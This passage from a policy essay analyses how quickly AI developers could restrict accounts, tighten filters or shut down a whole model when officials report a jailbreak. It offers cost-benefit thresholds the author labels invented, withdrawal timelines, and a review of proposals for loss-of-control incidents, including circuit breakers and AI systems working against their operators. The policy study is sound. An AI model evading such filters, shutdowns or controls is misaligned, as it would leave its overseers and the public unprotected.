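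| One account | *Doe v. OpenAI*, April 2026 | One user | Order made four days after the lawsuit |
| Tighter filter | Fable 5's new classifier, June 2026 | Users whose requests it blocks | Ready within 18 days of the shutdown |
| One feature or region | Google's pause on Gemini's images of people, February 2024 | Users of that feature | No exact time |
| Whole model | Fable 5, June 2026 | Every user | 4 hours 38 minutes from letter to shutdown for one user |

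Only the last of these examples began with a government request for the restriction itself. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google paused Gemini's image feature after problems with what it produced. The best-known regional restriction was in Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in 2023 after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

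In two older cases, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after launch and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica three days after launch. These times don't measure how long either company took to act once it had decided to withdraw the model. Neither model had been available long enough for many customers to depend on it.

A stricter filter deserves more attention than it got in June. Fable 5's filter already blocks some harmless requests as a safety margin, and Anthropic now sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A developer could widen that margin for a few days, so that the older model answers nearly all requests related to hacking, while its engineers train a more precise filter. Programmers would be annoyed, but most users would hardly notice. The stricter filter may still miss some attacks, because a jailbreak is a way around filters.

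### One user in *Doe v. OpenAI*

Even restricting one person's access can be hard to get right. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, a woman asked a California court to keep her former boyfriend off ChatGPT. She alleges in her complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), that the chatbot fed his delusions and that he used it to write fake psychological reports about her.

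According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and an employee restored it the next day. In November she reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not follow up. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included bomb threats. A court found him unfit to stand trial, but later ordered his release because the state had been too slow to move him to a mental health facility.

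She wanted OpenAI to cut off his ChatGPT access, stop him from opening new accounts and tell her if he tried to return, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access*. OpenAI had already agreed to suspend his accounts. On 13 April, four days after she filed the complaint, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep them suspended until a hearing on 6 May, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*.

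The case cannot show how fast OpenAI carries out an order, because the suspension came before the order, which mainly stopped the company from restoring the account again. The order also came from a private lawsuit, so it is only indirect evidence of how OpenAI would treat a government's request.

OpenAI objected that the restriction might violate the user's right to free speech. It cited *Packingham v. North Carolina*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who wrote the posts, shared some of this concern. He saw no constitutional problem if OpenAI chose to cut the man off, but thought a court order was different, especially as the man was not part of the case and nobody heard his side. But he thought an emergency order might be justified for someone a court had found seriously ill and to have committed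 a crime.

### Acting before the check is finished

A company should act on a data request before verifying it if *p*, the probability that the request is genuine, is high enough that waiting would be more harmful than acting. This rule needs two changes when the request is to restrict a model with hundreds of millions of users.

In a request to restrict a model, *p* must be the probability that the official is both genuine and right about the danger. If she is 95% likely to be genuine, and genuine officials are right about half the time, *p* is about 48%. A call-back to her office that proved her identity would raise it only to 50%, because most of the doubt is about the technical question of whether the model is dangerous.

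The second change is that a restriction harms users even when the request is correct. If the developer can lift the restriction as soon as a check clears the model, it should act first when

*p* × danger removed per hour > harm to users per hour.

Suppose the model has 300 million users and an hour without it does each of them 0.00001 units of harm on average, on the scale where a death counts as 1,000. A complete shutdown then does 3,000 units of harm an hour. Suppose also that a real jailbreak does 1,000 units of harm an hour if attackers are only starting to try it, and 30,000 if an attack on hospitals is under way. These numbers and those in the table are all invented.

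| Measure | Harm to users per hour | Share of danger removed | Act first if attackers are starting to try it | Act first if an attack is under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter filter | 30 | 80% | *p* above 4% | *p* above 0.1% |
| One feature off | 300 | 90% | *p* above 33% | *p* above 1% |
| Whole model off | 3,000 | 100% | Never | *p* above 10% |

The 10% in the last row makes a shutdown look too easy to justify, because it comes from comparing the shutdown with doing nothing. Once the tighter filter is on, turning off the whole model removes only the remaining 20% of the danger, or 6,000 units an hour, while users lose another 2,970 units an hour. The shutdown is then worthwhile only if *p* is above about 50%.

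The threshold also rises when a shutdown is slow to reverse. Suppose the check takes four hours, and a mistaken shutdown then lasts another 24 hours while officials approve the model's return. With an attack under way and no filter, shutting down first saves *p* × 120,000 units. It loses 12,000 units during the check and (1 − *p*) × 72,000 afterwards. This raises the threshold from 10% to 44%. If the model's return took 18 days, the threshold would be much higher.

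Different numbers would change all these thresholds. But a shutdown does more harm when more people lose access, so a larger audience strengthens the case for tightening a filter first and shutting the model down only if the filter cannot stop the attack.

### How long would it take?

The next table estimates the total time needed to withdraw a whole model. The fast case assumes that the official sends working prompts to a developer that expects such requests. The slow case uses the longest times from June where they exist, but it does not reconstruct that day.

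| Stage | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Official prepares and sends the request | 40 minutes (assumed) | 13 hours (June, from Amazon's warning to the first timed call) |
| Company checks her identity | 5 minutes (assumed) | 1 hour (assumed) |
| Company reaches someone who can decide | 15 minutes (assumed) | 75 minutes (June, reported) |
| Company judges the evidence and decides | 1 hour (assumed) | 7 hours 50 minutes (June, longest estimate) |
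| Access ends on the company's own products | 69 minutes (June, one user) | 69 minutes (June, one user) |
| Access ends on cloud platforms and resellers | 30 minutes more (assumed) | 6 hours 26 minutes more (June, latest public sign) |
| Someone confirms the result | 10 minutes (assumed) | 1 hour (assumed) |
| **Total** | **3 hours 49 minutes** | **31 hours 40 minutes** |

If she decides to ask at 21:00, the model is gone by 00:49 in the fast case and at 04:40 two mornings later in the slow case. The reseller figure in the slow case is probably too high, because it is measured up to Netlify's late notice. The 13 hours may include time before officials decided to ask for anything.

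The fast case may allow too much time for withdrawing the model. Anthropic had no known practice at withdrawing one this widely used, and a developer that had built and tested a single switch for this might need much less than 69 minutes. But the hour allowed for judging the evidence assumes that the two sides agree about what it shows, and could be too short if they don't.

A contact list helps most with checking the official's identity and finding someone who can decide. After the request arrives, those two stages take 20 of the 189 minutes in the fast case and 2 hours 15 minutes of the 18 hours 40 minutes in the slow one, only about a tenth in each. A standing channel would save much more time if it also settled what evidence officials must send and who will test it.

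Smaller restrictions need fewer stages. If the official wanted the developer to suspend one account, the response desk could probably decide without involving an executive or a cloud platform. Preparing the request would take 40 minutes and a good desk answers the police in 30 to 60, so she could expect a result in 70 to 100 minutes. A crude filter might take a few hours, but there is no public data on how long one takes.

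### Who has proposed emergency contacts?

Several researchers have proposed parts of such a channel. O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to set up communication lines and response plans with the relevant agencies. Their proposal mostly covers cases where a developer discovers the danger itself, restricts the model and tells officials. It is less helpful when officials discover the danger and the developer disagrees.

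*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed changes inside the American government, including a hotline staffed by AI security experts, auditors based at AI companies, an emergency unit, agreed triggers for action and regular drills. The hotline would mainly receive warnings. In one of the paper's scenarios, worried employees at an AI company do not know whom to call. But the hotline's experts could also help the CAISI official test a jailbreak before she phoned the developer, and auditors already inside the company could tell both sides whether it worked.

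Later proposals dealt more directly with shutting systems down. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) planned for AI systems that escape their developers' control, a more extreme case than a jailbreak. For China, Zhang and colleagues recommended dedicated channels between developers and authorities, the suspension of critically dangerous models, and regular exercises based on past incidents and near misses. China's non-binding emergency guidelines for generative AI, issued in September 2025, already advise companies to prepare in advance and sort incidents into four levels of severity.

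Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes accidents from cases where an AI system works against its operators. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic shutdowns like those that halt stock trading. For a hostile system, he prefers steps that officials authorise one at a time. A circuit breaker could remove the longest stage after the request arrives, because people would have made the decision beforehand. However, it needs a signal that a machine can measure, such as a sudden jump in blocked requests, and a disagreement about how dangerous a jailbreak is does not provide one.

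The arrangements in force by December 2026 mostly require companies to report to governments. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Zhang and colleagues. The EU's voluntary code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. New York's 72-hour rule takes effect in January 2027. Even California's limit is more than six times as long as the whole fast case.

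Reports like these could warn officials of a danger, but they do not determine what happens next. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists as a main point that response capacity exists only on paper. The Future Society also says that no US federal plan governs what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. CNAS (2025), a Washington research centre, found that the US government's AI Action Plan left open questions about who had the authority to act. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates preparedness partly on emergency plans, coordination between agencies and exercises since 2024.

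Nobody appears to have proposed police emergency data requests as a template for restricting AI. The closest comparison is in an opinion piece. *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* cites the round-the-clock contact points that help police forces cooperate on cybercrime, and concludes that agreed triggers, named coordinators and fast communication save time. That is plausible, but those contact points connect governments with each other, so they do not show how quickly a company would agree to withdraw its product.

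### Does the analogy fail?

A critic could say that response desks are fast because their work is routine, follows a fixed test and affects one person at a time. A developer might receive only one request a year to withdraw a model and have no agreed test for judging it, and granting the request could disrupt hospitals and businesses.

Developers could partly recreate these conditions. Drills would give staff practice in using the switch that restricts a model, phoning the right contacts and working with resellers. Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreaks could provide a test for when to act. Starting with an account or a filter, rather than the whole model, would keep the restriction small.

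I think this answers the objection for single accounts and perhaps for filters, but not for whole models. Even if a drill teaches an engineer how to withdraw a model in ten minutes, her chief executive must still judge whether the government is right about a new jailbreak, and he has far more to lose from a mistake than a reviewer who releases a connection log. *Doe v. OpenAI* suggests that judgment can fail even over a single account. If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI closed the account quickly and then made the wrong decision about reopening it.

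### Could officials use the channel to coerce companies?

A private phone line might let officials obtain restrictions that no court would allow them to order. The US Supreme Court ruled on a similar problem in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. The Court held this unconstitutional, even though the commission could not ban a book itself.

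In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association pursue its claim against Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator. It alleged that Vullo had offered to be lenient about insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun organisations. The Court said officials may try to persuade a company but may not use state power to punish or suppress views they dislike. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, courts can consider the official's tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened and whether the official mentioned consequences.

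The calls to Anthropic on 12 June, which reportedly came with a 90-minute deadline, would raise concerns on several of these points because they came from a government that could impose export controls. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* (2025) lists informal influence as one of five ways governments intervene in AI, along with binding rules, softer guidance, investment and procurement. An official may not need to make a threat if the company hopes to win government contracts.

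When the danger is real, a government has a good answer to the charge of censorship. Asking a company to stop a model from attacking hospitals does not punish anyone's opinion, and the courts have not settled how far free speech law protects a model's answers. But an official who dislikes a model's answers about politics could also call it a security risk, so the developer needs to see evidence before it agrees to a restriction.

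A formal channel can also make coercion easier to challenge than private calls. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and several social media users sued, claiming that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court ruled against them without deciding whether the pressure was lawful, largely because they could not show that it had caused the restrictions they faced or was likely to cause more. Users who lose access to an AI model would have a similar problem if the developer withdrew it quietly after a phone call. They would have a much better chance if the developer published the request and said it had acted on it, as Anthropic did with the June order.

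Every restriction request should therefore be in writing, even if a phone call comes first. It should name the official, state whether compliance is voluntary, include the evidence and give an end date. Writing it might take ten minutes, compared with the hour or more needed to judge the evidence. The developer could publish the request within a few days, leaving out any details that would help attackers.

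Refusing a request can still be risky for a company, even if the form calls it voluntary. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 less than two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models offline. Apple, by contrast, can turn down emergency data requests without a legal penalty. If AI developers never refuse a restriction request, or lose contracts whenever they do, the requests are orders in practice and officials should have to use a power that a court can review.
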